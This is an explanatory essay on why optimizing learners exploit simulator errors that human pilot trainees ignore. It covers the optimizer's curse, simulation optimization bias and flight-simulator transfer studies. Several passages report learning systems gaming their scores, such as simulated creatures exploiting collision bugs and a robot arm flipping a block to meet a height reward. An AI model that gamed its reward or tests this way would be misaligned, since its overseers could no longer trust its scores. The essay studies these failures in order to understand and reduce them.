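# Why optimizing learners exploit simulator errors that human trainees ignore

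## Two kinds of trainee in an imperfect simulator

A training simulator is a computer model of a real system that lets a person or program practise without the expense and danger of the real thing. Pilots have trained in flight simulators for decades. Roboticists and machine learning researchers use simulated physics to train the programs that control walking robots, mechanical arms and drones. No simulator matches reality exactly, and people and programs seem to cope with the mismatch very differently.

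A fault in a simulator's collision code might throw a body into the air when two surfaces touch in a certain way. A pilot who meets this fault in a flight simulator knows that aircraft do not do this, tells the instructor and flies on. In the United States, an instructor who discovers a discrepancy in a flight simulation training device (FSTD) must have it logged at the end of the session, under the Code of Federal Regulations section *Logging FSTD discrepancies* (2006). A learning program scored on the height it reaches will instead repeat the collision, because nothing else it has tried scores so well. Something very similar happened to Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher who bred simulated creatures for swimming, walking and jumping in the early 1990s. Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that some of his jumpers knocked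 the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and sent them up "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers".

### What a simulator computes, and why it errs

A simulator holds a description of the system at one moment, called the state: for an aircraft, its position, speed, attitude, fuel and so on. It takes an action, such as a movement of the stick or a torque at a robot's knee, and computes the state a moment later. Then it does the same again. In symbols,

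s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)),

where s is the state, a the action and T the simulated physics. The interval from t to t+1 is the time step, typically a few milliseconds in robotics. The real system has a T of its own, and a simulator error is any difference between how the simulator behaves and how the real system behaves, whatever the origin of the difference. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, state flatly that "there are no perfect simulators".

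Some of the error comes from the time steps. Real motion is continuous, but a computer has to approximate it in jumps, which is called numerical integration. The simplest recipe, Euler's method, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant through each step. A real weight on a frictionless spring would swing for ever with the same energy. Under Euler's method, each step multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second, and the added energy has no physical source. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 0.4 per cent of its energy at every step, and one that swings ten times a second gains about 39 per cent. Shorter steps or a better recipe would reduce the gain, but they take more computing time, and developers often decide against them. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied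 Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, many simulation pipelines simplify contact and use coarse time steps for efficiency, so the resulting motion may look plausible but be dynamically wrong.

Other errors are omissions. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that most robot simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, whereas real limbs bend and vibrate under load. Few simulators model the battery. A real battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current, which reduces the available torque, so a simulated robot can make sudden movements that the real machine cannot. Friction is hard to measure and changes with wear.

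Some simulator errors are plain bugs. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced one in PhysX, a physics engine that several robot benchmarks use. A simulated robot puts a can in a basket and lets go. Because of a fixed numerical threshold, the engine's collision code mishandles small pieces of thin wall and detects an overlap between the can and the basket, with a median depth of 21.5 mm, when they are not touching. The engine then removes the whole overlap within one 4 ms step, which implies a speed of 5.4 metres per second. In one episode the can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. How an engine corrects an overlap greatly affects how often the can is thrown out. When Zhou and colleagues set the can at 300 resting poses in the basket, PhysX threw it out in 91 per cent of them. MuJoCo, another physics engine,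 spreads the correction over about fifteen times as long and threw it out in 5 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues were testing finished control programs, not training new ones, and the fault mostly hurt the programs' results. One program failed 44 times on five container tasks, and 40 of those failures contained such an ejection. So did 19 of its successes, most of them on the can task, where a thrown can may drop back into the basket. Ten of the 19 became failures when replayed with the ejection slowed down, so an error of this kind can raise a program's score as well as lower it.

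A last source of error is lack of data. Some simulators, called learned world models, are neural networks that have learned from recordings to predict the next state, with little or no hand-written physics. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined such networks for a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D. The networks predicted held-out recordings accurately, but their training data of 10,000 recorded rows contained no falls, so they had no examples of falling to learn from. When control programs trained inside the networks' predictions, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. The same programs fell in all 80 episodes when physics, rather than the network, governed the motion.

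That result bears on the meaning of fidelity, which is how closely a simulator matches the real system on stated tests. These networks had high fidelity when tested on held-out recordings, but they were useless for training. Measured fidelity depends heavily on which situations the test covers. One measure in Aljalbout and colleagues averages the disagreement between simulated and real next states over the situations and actions that occur in the real system. An error in a situation that never occurs there does not affect the average, but a learner in the simulator may still encounter it.

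### How a learner turns a score into behaviour

The control program that a learner adjusts is its policy: the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In current robotics the policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers inside the network. Someone has to tell the learner what counts as doing well, and does so with a reward, a number that the simulator hands out at each time step, for instance the distance walked during that step. The total over one run is the return. Designers often discount later rewards, so that the return is

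r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …

with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for slightly over a third of its face value. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the return simply as a numeric score of the policy's performance.

In reinforcement learning, the policy runs in the simulator for one trial, with some randomness in its choices, and the algorithm records the states, actions and rewards. It then adjusts the numbers in the policy so that actions that led to a high return become more likely and the others less likely, and runs the next trial. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and gives each one a trial and a score (here called fitness), without tracking which actions earned it. It discards the low scorers and replaces them with randomly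 altered copies and crosses of the survivors. Sims typically kept 300 creatures, let a fifth of them survive each round and continued for 50 to 100 generations, or well over ten thousand trials per run. Both methods are optimizing learners, meaning that they change behaviour to raise a numerical score over many trials.

Neither procedure's update contains any information about the real world beyond what the simulator and the score supply. Two creatures that reach the same height get the same fitness, even if one pushed off with its legs and the other was lifted by a collision error. If the second goes slightly higher, it leaves more offspring. A pilot comes to the simulator with years of evidence from outside it about how bodies move, and usually with some experience of aircraft.

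The reality gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the real system, measured as its expected return in simulation minus its expected return in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues call this loss the "performance gap" and reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments. A gap can arise even when the policy has learned a sensible gait, for example because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. It can also arise because the policy never learned a sensible gait and owed its score to the simulator's faults.

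### Faulty physics and faulty scoring

A simulator exploit is behaviour that scores well only because of a simulator error and would fail in the real system. It is easy to confuse with reward misspecification, in which the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, though the physics may be sound. Lehman and colleagues describe an example of each from Sims's creatures. Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a reel of "bloopers" that preserves some of the unexpected methods of cheating.

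On land, Sims scored creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like crawling, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Falling converted their height into speed, and some somersaulted to maintain it. In water, creatures twitched small body parts very fast and moved at impossible speeds. Sims's simulator then used Euler's method, which errs most on rapid motion, as the spring example shows, and the twitching gained "free energy" from the accumulated error.

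A flawless simulator would have eliminated the twitching swimmers but not the tall bodies that fell over, since real towers fall too. Sims dealt with the fallers by changing the test so that each creature had time to settle before the measurement began, while the swimmers required better physics. The difference matters for any comparison with pilots because a fidelity standard covers only the physics and can't correct a bad scoring rule.

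*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such cases from the AI company DeepMind, groups both kinds together. In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. In another, a simulated walker used a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute both to the designer's false assumptions about the task, which in the walker's case concerned physics. This is a fair description of the designer's position, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide what to repair.

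It can also be hard to tell a simulator exploit from a misspecified fitness function. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a physicists' energy model, that placed all the atoms at a single point. They classify the case as a misspecified fitness function, which is understandable because the model was the score. But real carbon atoms could not do this, and a correct energy model would have ruled it out, so by the test applied to Sims's creatures it is a simulator exploit.

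### Four positions

There is disagreement about why pilots and learners differ and about how to fix the problem. A view on the cause does not settle which fix is right.

Many roboticists hold that optimization is enough to explain why learners exploit simulator errors. Muratore and colleagues write that the imperfections of a physics simulation "will automatically be exploited by any optimization method". On this view, a search for the highest simulated return favours whatever raises that return, including errors, so no intention to cheat is needed. Pilots don't exploit the errors because their goal is to fly the real aircraft and because they can tell simulator artifacts from how an aircraft really behaves. If this is right, human trainees have a skill at filtering out faults that the learner lacks.

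The rival explanation is that people exploit simulators less only because nobody pays them by the simulator's score or gives them ten thousand attempts at it. Lehman and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, which hold that a measure of success becomes corrupt once people are under direct pressure to maximize it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies homework to get the right answers. But these cases involve bad scoring in the real world, not errors in simulated physics. They make it plausible that people would exploit a simulator's faults under the same incentives, but they don't show that people do.

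Regulators already decide which flight simulators are good enough for training, in the United States under the federal rules titled *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*. Stricter standards of this kind might keep simulator error so small that it no longer matters whether the trainee is a human or an optimizing learner. But the tested conditions may not include all the ones a policy will visit. In simulation, the failed policies for the four-legged robot went 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the policy from the robot model's original authors.

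The alternative is to accept an imperfect simulator and change the training. In domain randomization, which Muratore and colleagues use, the learner trains across many variants of the simulator with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients or delays, so that a trick that depends on one particular value stops working. Aljalbout and colleagues lend support to this approach by arguing that exact replication of the real dynamics is neither achievable in practice nor necessary, provided the policy is robust to the differences. However, the variants may not differ in the right respect. In the PhysX tests, a can ten times heavier still flew out of the basket in 90 per cent of poses, so randomizing its mass would have done little to remove that fault.

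## The case that optimization itself seeks out simulator errors

Roboticists who blame optimization base their argument on which errors are left once a search has finished. Write the score that a policy gets in simulation as

Ĵ(θ) = J(θ) + e(θ),

where θ stands for the numbers inside the policy, J(θ) is the return the policy would collect on the real system, and e(θ) is the amount by which the simulator gets that return wrong. Suppose the errors have no overall lean, so that across all possible policies they average zero. The learner receives only the sum. A policy with a positive error scores better than it deserves, so the learner keeps it and tries variations on it. A policy with a negative error scores worse than it deserves, and the learner drops it. The policy that survives training will therefore tend to have a positive error, although the simulator had no bias in either direction.

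Many algorithms change θ in small steps, each in a direction that raises the score, and they also exploit simulator errors. The slope of Ĵ is the slope of J plus the slope of e, so each step follows the slope of the error as well as that of the real return. Training settles where Ĵ is level. If the error still has a slope there, the real return must have an equal slope in the opposite direction. A small change to the policy would then improve it on the real robot, but the simulated score would not rise, because e would fall by as much as J rose.

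Simulator errors that lower scores can make a learner abandon methods that would work in reality, rather than exploit the error. The PhysX fault that threw cans out of baskets mostly lowered the scores of programs that triggered it. A learner trained in that simulator would tend to avoid any placement that triggered the fault, including those that work well with a real basket.

In their review *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2022) report an earlier hypothesis that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator models poorly. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) go further in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, writing that a reinforcement learning algorithm will "inevitably discover and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies" in a simulator. They also show that finding the policy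 whose simulated value is furthest from its real value is closely related to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error there. A learner with that reward would seek errors that lower its simulated performance as readily as errors that raise it, whereas a learner with the usual reward benefits only from errors that raise it.

### The simulation optimization bias

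Muratore and colleagues gave the argument an exact form for learners that train in randomized simulators. Let ξ stand for the physical parameters of one simulator, drawn at random from some distribution. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of policy θ in that simulator. The designer wants the policy with the highest average over the whole distribution, J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]. Training can use only a finite number n of draws, so the learner maximizes the average over those:

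Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

For any single policy fixed in advance, this estimate is right on average: E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = J(θ). The bias comes in with the maximum. Whatever the draws happen to be, the best score found is at least as high as the score of any particular policy, so max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ). Averaging both sides over the draws gives E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(θ). This holds for every θ, including the policy that is truly best, and so

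E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ).

The left side minus the right side is the simulation optimization bias, the average amount by which the best score found in simulation overstates the best score truly attainable. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function, and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average.

A small example has two policies and two equally likely simulators. Policy A scores 12 in the first simulator and 8 in the second, and policy B scores 8 and 12, so both average 10. A learner that trains in only one simulator picks the policy that scores 12 there, which overstates its average by 2. This overstatement is the bias. A learner that trains equally in both finds a best average score of 10, so the bias is zero. Muratore and colleagues call the bias "always positive", but under their formula it can also be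 zero, which happens when the same policy is best whichever simulators are drawn.

In their illustration, someone in a catapult on either Mars or Venus must set the spring to be thrown as low as possible, without knowing which planet it is. The bias shrank steadily as the number of draws grew, but it was still about 0.9 metres with 30 draws. The disappointment in the chosen policy is usually larger than the bias, because that policy is rarely the best one and its shortfall from the best, called the optimality gap, adds to the bias.

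All this assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the training simulators. If the simulators cover a range of floor friction and the real floor falls within it, the real floor is much like one more draw. Muratore and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee that the assumption holds for a real machine. Their training algorithm, SPOTA, which stops once an estimate related to the bias is low enough, also depends on it. If every simulator in the set has perfectly rigid limbs, no draw resembles a robot whose limbs bend, and J(θ) is no longer the robot's real return. The inequality doesn't cover errors that all the simulators share, which could just as well make the scores too low. For example, too much friction in every simulator might lower the scores on a sliding task.

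A designer with a single hand-built simulator can still apply the result by treating that simulator as one draw (n = 1) from a range of possible simulators centred on the truth. This assumption is reasonable for an error in measuring a robot's mass but poor for a bug, since there is no reason to think that collision code is correct on average. The informal argument at the start of this section requires only that the error differ between policies, so that choosing by score also means choosing by error.

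### From stochastic programming to the optimizer's curse

Muratore and colleagues trace the mathematics to 1989, when Hobbs and Hepenstal proved for linear programs that optimization is optimistic whenever the objective's coefficients are estimated with error. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, studied planners who must make decisions, such as where to station a fleet of vehicles, before they know the demand. One of their test problems, a telecommunications network, had about 10⁷⁰ possible scenarios, so a planner can only sample some and find the cheapest plan for those. On average, that plan's cost across the sampled scenarios is at or below the true minimum, and it rises towards the minimum as the sample grows. Mak and colleagues explain that optimizing against a few scenarios amounts to having "inside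 information" about them. They used the result to bound how far a given plan is from the best one.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) found the same effect in decision analysis and gave it its name. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most the best option's true value. So the chosen option is overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose overestimate averages zero.

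The proof does not mention reinforcement learning or physics. Smith and Winkler were thinking of people who choose among projects using a consultant's estimates. People who select by score are therefore as exposed to the curse as any algorithm, so pilots cannot be protected simply because they are human. Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates sceptically and combining them with prior estimates of value, which pulls an astonishing figure back towards what was plausible beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior probabilities should come from. Pilots have an obvious source in their experience of real aircraft, which the learner lacks.

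### The best of many trials

Suppose that every policy truly scores 100, and that the simulator's score for each one has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. Smith and Winkler calculated that the best of three such estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best of ten by 1.54. The best of ten policies therefore appears to score about 107.7 on average. The same calculation gives about 116.2 for the best of 1,000 and about 124.3 for the best of a million. A plot of the best score so far would rise throughout training, even though every policy's real performance stayed at 100.

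The average overestimate grows more slowly as candidates are added, however. For normal errors it is at most σ√(2 ln N), where σ is their standard deviation and N is the number of candidates. Going from a thousand candidates to a million adds about 8 points, half of what the first thousand added.

The candidates in a real search are also far from independent. A learner's policy changes little in one update, so the simulator's errors on the old and new versions are nearly the same. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated by a fixed amount. There is a 75 per cent chance that at least one option looks too good if the errors are independent, but only a 50 per cent chance if they always agree, in which case the average overestimate is zero. In the example with 1,000 policies, a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of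 errors would halve the overestimate from 16.2 points to 8.1, about the same as with 12 independent policies. The number of trials is therefore a poor measure of how many effectively different candidates the search has compared.

Independent sampling also doesn't quite describe a hill-climbing learner, because each trial gives the learner some information about where the next improvement lies. It therefore doesn't rely only on luck to find simulator errors that inflate its score, and it may reach a policy that a million random guesses would have missed.

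Tests on a physical robot provide some evidence of the predicted pattern. *Body Randomization Reduces the Sim-to-Real Gap for Compliant Quadruped Locomotion* compared controllers optimized with and without random variation in the simulated body of a four-legged robot. Those optimized without it did better in simulation but worse on the real robot. This result is consistent with the curse, but it does not show which simulator errors the controllers relied on.

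### A fault met once in a million trials

Normally distributed noise is a poor model of most bugs, because a bug usually either happens or doesn't, as with the can that flew out of the basket in PhysX. Suppose instead that a simulator is perfect except for one fault, which an untrained policy triggers once in a million trials and which adds 20 points to the score when it occurs.

If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each trial, a pilot who flies 50 sessions, counting each session as one trial, meets it with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. This may understate the probability, since a session contains many manoeuvres, but even if each session offered a thousand separate chances to set off the fault, it would be just under 5 per cent. A learner that runs ten million trials meets the fault ten times on average and has about a 0.005 per cent chance of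 never meeting it.

This difference does not depend on how pilots think. Even a pilot who could not recognize simulator artifacts would almost never exploit this one, because they would almost never encounter it. Comparing pilots with learners without accounting for the number of trials may therefore make pilots appear to have a skill that was not tested.

The fault would also be very hard to find through normal checks of the simulator, because before training it adds only 0.00002 points to the average score. Dann and colleagues similarly argue that a learned simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on a single crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

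To meet a fault once is not yet to exploit it. The update rule closes the gap, provided that something the policy does sets off the fault. Let p be the probability that the policy takes the action that triggers it, and let z be the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). In a basic form of reinforcement learning, a trial that includes this action changes z by

α(R − b)(1 − p),

where R is the return of the trial, b is the usual return and α is the step size. With α = 0.1 and a bonus of 20 points, the first encounter raises z by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The next encounter then comes after about 135,000 trials instead of a million, and it multiplies the odds again. After seven encounters the policy performs the trick in nearly half of its trials. The first encounter takes a million trials on average, and the other six together take only about 157,000. Practical algorithms often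 limit how much one batch of trials can change the policy, which slows this process without reversing it.

Copying has the same effect in evolutionary search. Sims used a population of 300 with one-in-five survival, so a survivor and its offspring filled five places on average. If one creature found an unbeatable trick and passed it on intact, 5 creatures would have it after one round, 25 after two and 125 after three, and the whole population could have it after four.

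Both calculations fail if the fault occurs at random, regardless of what the policy does. The update would still reinforce whichever action came just before the bonus, but that action would earn nothing extra the next time, so nothing would strengthen the habit further.

### When errors go unexploited

"Inevitably" is too strong, because learners cannot exploit some simulator errors. Dann and colleagues describe an environment with a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy exactly the right value. An error that adds the same ten points to every policy is also harmless, because it leaves their order unchanged. If no policy's score is off by more than one point, the policy that scores highest in simulation can be at most two points worse in reality than the best one.

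Selection also does less harm when the candidates' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose estimates have a standard deviation of one. The average disappointment is 0.85 with no spacing, 0.54 with a spacing of one standard deviation, and 0.07 with a spacing of three. At a spacing of one, the truly best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so it overstated how quickly disappointment falls as the spacing grows.

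Studies of data-driven decisions, which use statistical models in place of simulators, have found overestimates of very different sizes. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested rules for choosing who should receive a limited treatment. The estimated value of the optimized rule was too high by 23.6 per cent on one dataset and 6.9 per cent on another, but slightly too low on two others. In the simulations in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), the overestimate was moderate for two kinds of model and extreme for a third, boosted decision trees, probably because their predictions are unstable. The inequality holds in general, but its practical importance has to be measured in each case.

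A policy with an inflated score can still be good. Suppose the true scores in the earlier example vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the same as the simulator's errors. The best of 1,000 independent policies then appears to score about 122.9 and truly scores about 111.5. It does about 11 points worse in reality than in the simulator, but is still well above average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on the reward models used to train language models, proves a more general result. If the errors are independent of the true values, large errors are sufficiently rare, and the true values have no ceiling, then selecting for higher and higher scores also yields higher and higher true value.

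Without those conditions, the outlook is much worse. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors weaken the correlation between score and goal only slowly as the score rises, but power-law errors, which are much more often enormous, can make it negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the result also depends on how the error is related to the goal, and constructs a case in which the largest errors occur where the true values are lowest, so maximizing the score minimizes the goal.

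A slightly wrong mass or friction coefficient is probably one of the milder errors. It inflates the score somewhat and leaves the policy somewhat worse than it could have been. A bug in the collision code can be more dangerous, because it can raise the score a great deal at once and the policy that gains most from it may be useless at the real task. Sims's colliding jumpers got their height from such a bug and would not have left the ground without it.

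## The case that pilots filter out simulator artifacts

The optimizer's curse applies to any learner, human or machine, that selects by score. The argument that pilots filter out simulator artifacts must therefore be that they don't select by score alone. It rests on five mechanisms, some of which would protect even a pilot with no talent for spotting faults.

### Why a pilot might leave a fault alone

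In the notation of the previous section, a learner maximizes the simulated score Ĵ, whereas a pilot wants a high J, the result in the real system, and treats the simulator as evidence about it. A landing technique that works only because the simulated runway has too much grip is useless to someone who has to land a real aircraft. Pilots also want to pass tests in simulators, so they care about their simulated performance too, but a trick that would earn a high numerical reward is less likely to satisfy an examiner who watches the whole flight.

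Pilots also learn from flying real aircraft what to distrust in a simulator. Someone with a thousand flying hours expects the nose to rise at a certain rate when they pull back on the stick, and a simulator that responds differently will seem wrong. These expectations should be most reliable in ordinary flight, where pilots have the most experience. They should be less reliable for an engine failure on take-off, which few pilots have experienced, yet practising for such emergencies is one of the main reasons for having simulators.

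Pilots get few simulator sessions, so they seldom encounter a rare simulator error, as the earlier calculation showed. When they do, they have little time to perfect a trick that exploits it. Enough extra practice would remove this protection.

An instructor can stop the exercise when something odd happens, explain that the real aircraft would behave differently and start again. A trainee can disregard part of what happened when told to, whereas a learner's update uses the whole return, including any points that came from a fault. Instructors also choose the exercises and can avoid the ones that a device simulates badly, but only if they know about the fault.

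Exploiting a simulator fault also gains a pilot nothing in ordinary airline service. A pilot who brings a false habit to the real aircraft has a chance to correct it there, even without having foreseen the problem during training. For an emergency procedure, however, the first such chance may come in a real emergency.

### What simulator practice saves in the aircraft

If simulators taught mostly wrong habits, practice in them would not help anyone fly. Transfer of training is the effect of simulator practice on performance in the real aircraft, and a common measure of it is the transfer effectiveness ratio, the number of aircraft hours saved per simulator hour:

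TER = (C − E) / S.

C is the aircraft time a control group needs to reach some standard without simulator practice. E is the aircraft time a group with simulator practice needs, and S is that group's simulator time. At a ratio of 1, an hour in the simulator replaces an hour in the aircraft. A negative ratio would mean that simulator practice lengthened the flight training.

In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) measured the ratio for beginners at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft, alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee. The table shows the average aircraft time of the students who passed the final flight check.

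| Hours in trainer | Hours in aircraft | Aircraft hours saved | TER | Saving per additional trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

For the three-hour group, the ratio is (45.42 − 40.26) / 3 = 1.72, so each hour in a fairly crude trainer replaced more than an hour and a half of flying. The next four trainer hours saved only 1.64 flying hours in total, or 0.41 each. At the prices of the time, an hour in the trainer had to save 0.73 hours in the aircraft to pay for itself, and it stopped doing so between the fourth and fifth hours.

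These figures leave out the students who failed. The pass rate was 93 per cent in the three-hour group and 59 per cent in the 11-hour group, a difference that Povenmire and Roscoe attribute to chance in such small groups. If the trainer had misled some of the weakest students and they failed, the ratio would not include their results. A second measure, based on when each student's scores reached a fixed standard, gave nearly the same savings, but the results varied so much between students that the differences were not statistically significant.

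The same investigators had found a larger saving in 1969, when 11 hours in the GAT-1 saved 11 hours of flying. The comparable saving in the later experiment was 7.2 hours. The difference could easily be chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors contributed to it. In 1969 the trainers were new and the instructors put up with their breakdowns. By the second experiment the instructors had lost patience with the machines' "frequently crippled condition". If they are right, the value of a faulty trainer depends partly on how the instructor handles the faults.

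Later reviews support the general finding. For their 1992 meta-analysis, Hays, Jacobs, Prince and Salas searched 247 reports and found 26 experiments with enough information to use, 19 on jets and seven on helicopters. More than 90 per cent of the jet comparisons favoured combined simulator and aircraft training over aircraft training alone, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training*, though this figure doesn't show how large the benefit was. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, describe a more detailed test by Macchiarella and colleagues, in which one group of beginners did nearly half of their training in a ground device. Transfer was positive on 33 of 34 flying tasks. How best to use such devices is less clear. Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased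 flight trainers*, reviewed 19 studies from 56 years and found it hard to draw unambiguous conclusions.

However, a transfer ratio is a net figure. A student who saves five hours may have gained six from good habits and lost one unlearning a bad habit. The Illinois students also flew a real aircraft for nearly 40 hours during the course, which gave them plenty of time to unlearn anything false they had picked up in the simulator. A policy that goes straight from simulator to robot has no such period of correction unless someone adds one.

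### How far regulators trust simulators

Airline pilots can train with far less aircraft time than that. In 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added an appendix to its rules that let airlines use simulators for up to 100 per cent of required training, testing and checking, depending on the quality of the device. By 2006, most major US carriers did most or all of their training and checking in simulators. *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* (Bürki-Cohen and Go, 2005) describes "zero flight time" programmes, in which pilots complete all their training and evaluation for an aircraft in the simulator. They then begin flying the real aircraft under supervision, with responsibility for safety from the start.

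This system would be hard to sustain if simulator errors regularly gave pilots dangerous habits. Still, the record of airline service is not a controlled comparison. A commenter on the FAA's 2006 simulator rule asked for statistics proving that simulator training had reduced accidents. The FAA replied that the rule did not make simulators compulsory, and offered no figures.

The FAA's stated view is that training works best when the simulator closely matches the aircraft, and it gives more training credit to better devices. Its policy is not based on a belief that pilots see through errors. However, one provision does rely on pilots to detect them. If no approved programme has used a simulator for a year, an organization can remain responsible for it provided that a pilot qualified on the aircraft flies the simulator and confirms that it performs and handles like the aircraft. That pilot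 is looking for differences, which is easier than noticing them while dealing with a failed engine.

### Flying with the motion switched off

Experimenters have tested pilots' tolerance of simulator error most thoroughly for physical motion. Most airline simulators stand on six extending legs that tilt and push the cockpit. The legs are short, so they can imitate the start of an acceleration but cannot sustain it. The simulator must also add false movements to keep the cockpit within the legs' reach, according to *Simulator Training*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb. Even the best of these machines therefore give the pilot some wrong sensations.

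Researchers at the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, ran four FAA-sponsored experiments to test whether this motion helps at all. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, 2011) summarizes them. In the first three, one group of pilots trained with the motion on and another with it off, and neither group was told which. Both groups then flew the same simulator with the motion on, as a stand-in for the aircraft. Researchers call this design quasi-transfer, whereas a true transfer experiment ends in a real aircraft. The pilots ranged from aspiring first officers fresh from flight school to Boeing 747 captains. They practised engine failures on take-off and, in the second and third experiments, landings in shifting winds with one engine out of action. The researchers chose these manoeuvres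 because a sudden jolt should warn the pilot early.

The jolt did help a little during training. In the second experiment, pilots with motion reached for the rudder pedals 0.3 seconds sooner after an engine failed. The difference disappeared once everyone had motion, so pilots who had trained without the cue could use it as soon as it was available. Some differences persisted, but not all favoured the same group. Pilots trained without motion kept closer to the runway's centreline during one landing approach, while in two experiments pilots trained with motion held their take-off speed better. The researchers recorded nearly 80 measures, so they could expect a few differences by chance. In the fourth experiment, one group trained with a vibrating, heaving seat instead of a moving cockpit and showed little lasting disadvantage.

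The Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union that wants to keep the motion requirement, argues that the early results show only that pilots are adaptable. This objection matters for the question of artifacts, though Bürki-Cohen and colleagues treat it as weak, because a pilot who quickly adapts to a simulator's peculiarities is not ignoring them. The adaptation is harmless only if the pilot adapts back just as quickly in the aircraft. The Volpe pilots took their final test in a simulator, so their results do not show whether they would.

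Missing motion is also an unusual kind of error. Switching off the legs changes what the pilot feels, but the simulated aircraft responds to the controls exactly as before. In terms of the earlier equation, T is unchanged and the pilot has less information about the state, so the pilot cannot exploit the error to gain height or speed. The experiments therefore show that pilots can learn useful skills despite a poor cue, but they gave pilots no exploitable fault to refuse. If the flight model had contained one, the design could not have exposed it, because a trick that worked in training would have worked equally well in the final test.

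### Experts, novices and the real aircraft

In 2012 de Winter, Dodou and Mulder published a meta-analysis of 24 results on simulator motion, most of them older than the Volpe experiments. They measured the benefit of motion with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 or 0.3 is small and 0.8 is large.

For experienced pilots, the benefit was −0.01, effectively zero. This fits the idea that prior flying experience compensates for a simulator's flaws, particularly since the experiments with experts tended to involve sudden disturbances, for which motion should matter most. But experts may instead have had little left to learn in the simulator, so that no change to the equipment would have affected them much.

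The effect of motion varied widely with the type of task. It was 0.07 for ordinary manoeuvres in aeroplanes, 0.84 for correcting disturbances and 0.86 for helicopters, which are less stable. AVweb quotes the meta-analysis as finding that motion seems important for people with no flying experience who are learning such tasks. So not every trainee tolerates missing motion as well as those in the Volpe experiments did. *Beyond Full Flight Simulators* (2025), on virtual-reality training for helicopter pilots, cites the same 2012 analysis when it warns that limited motion may make initial training less effective.

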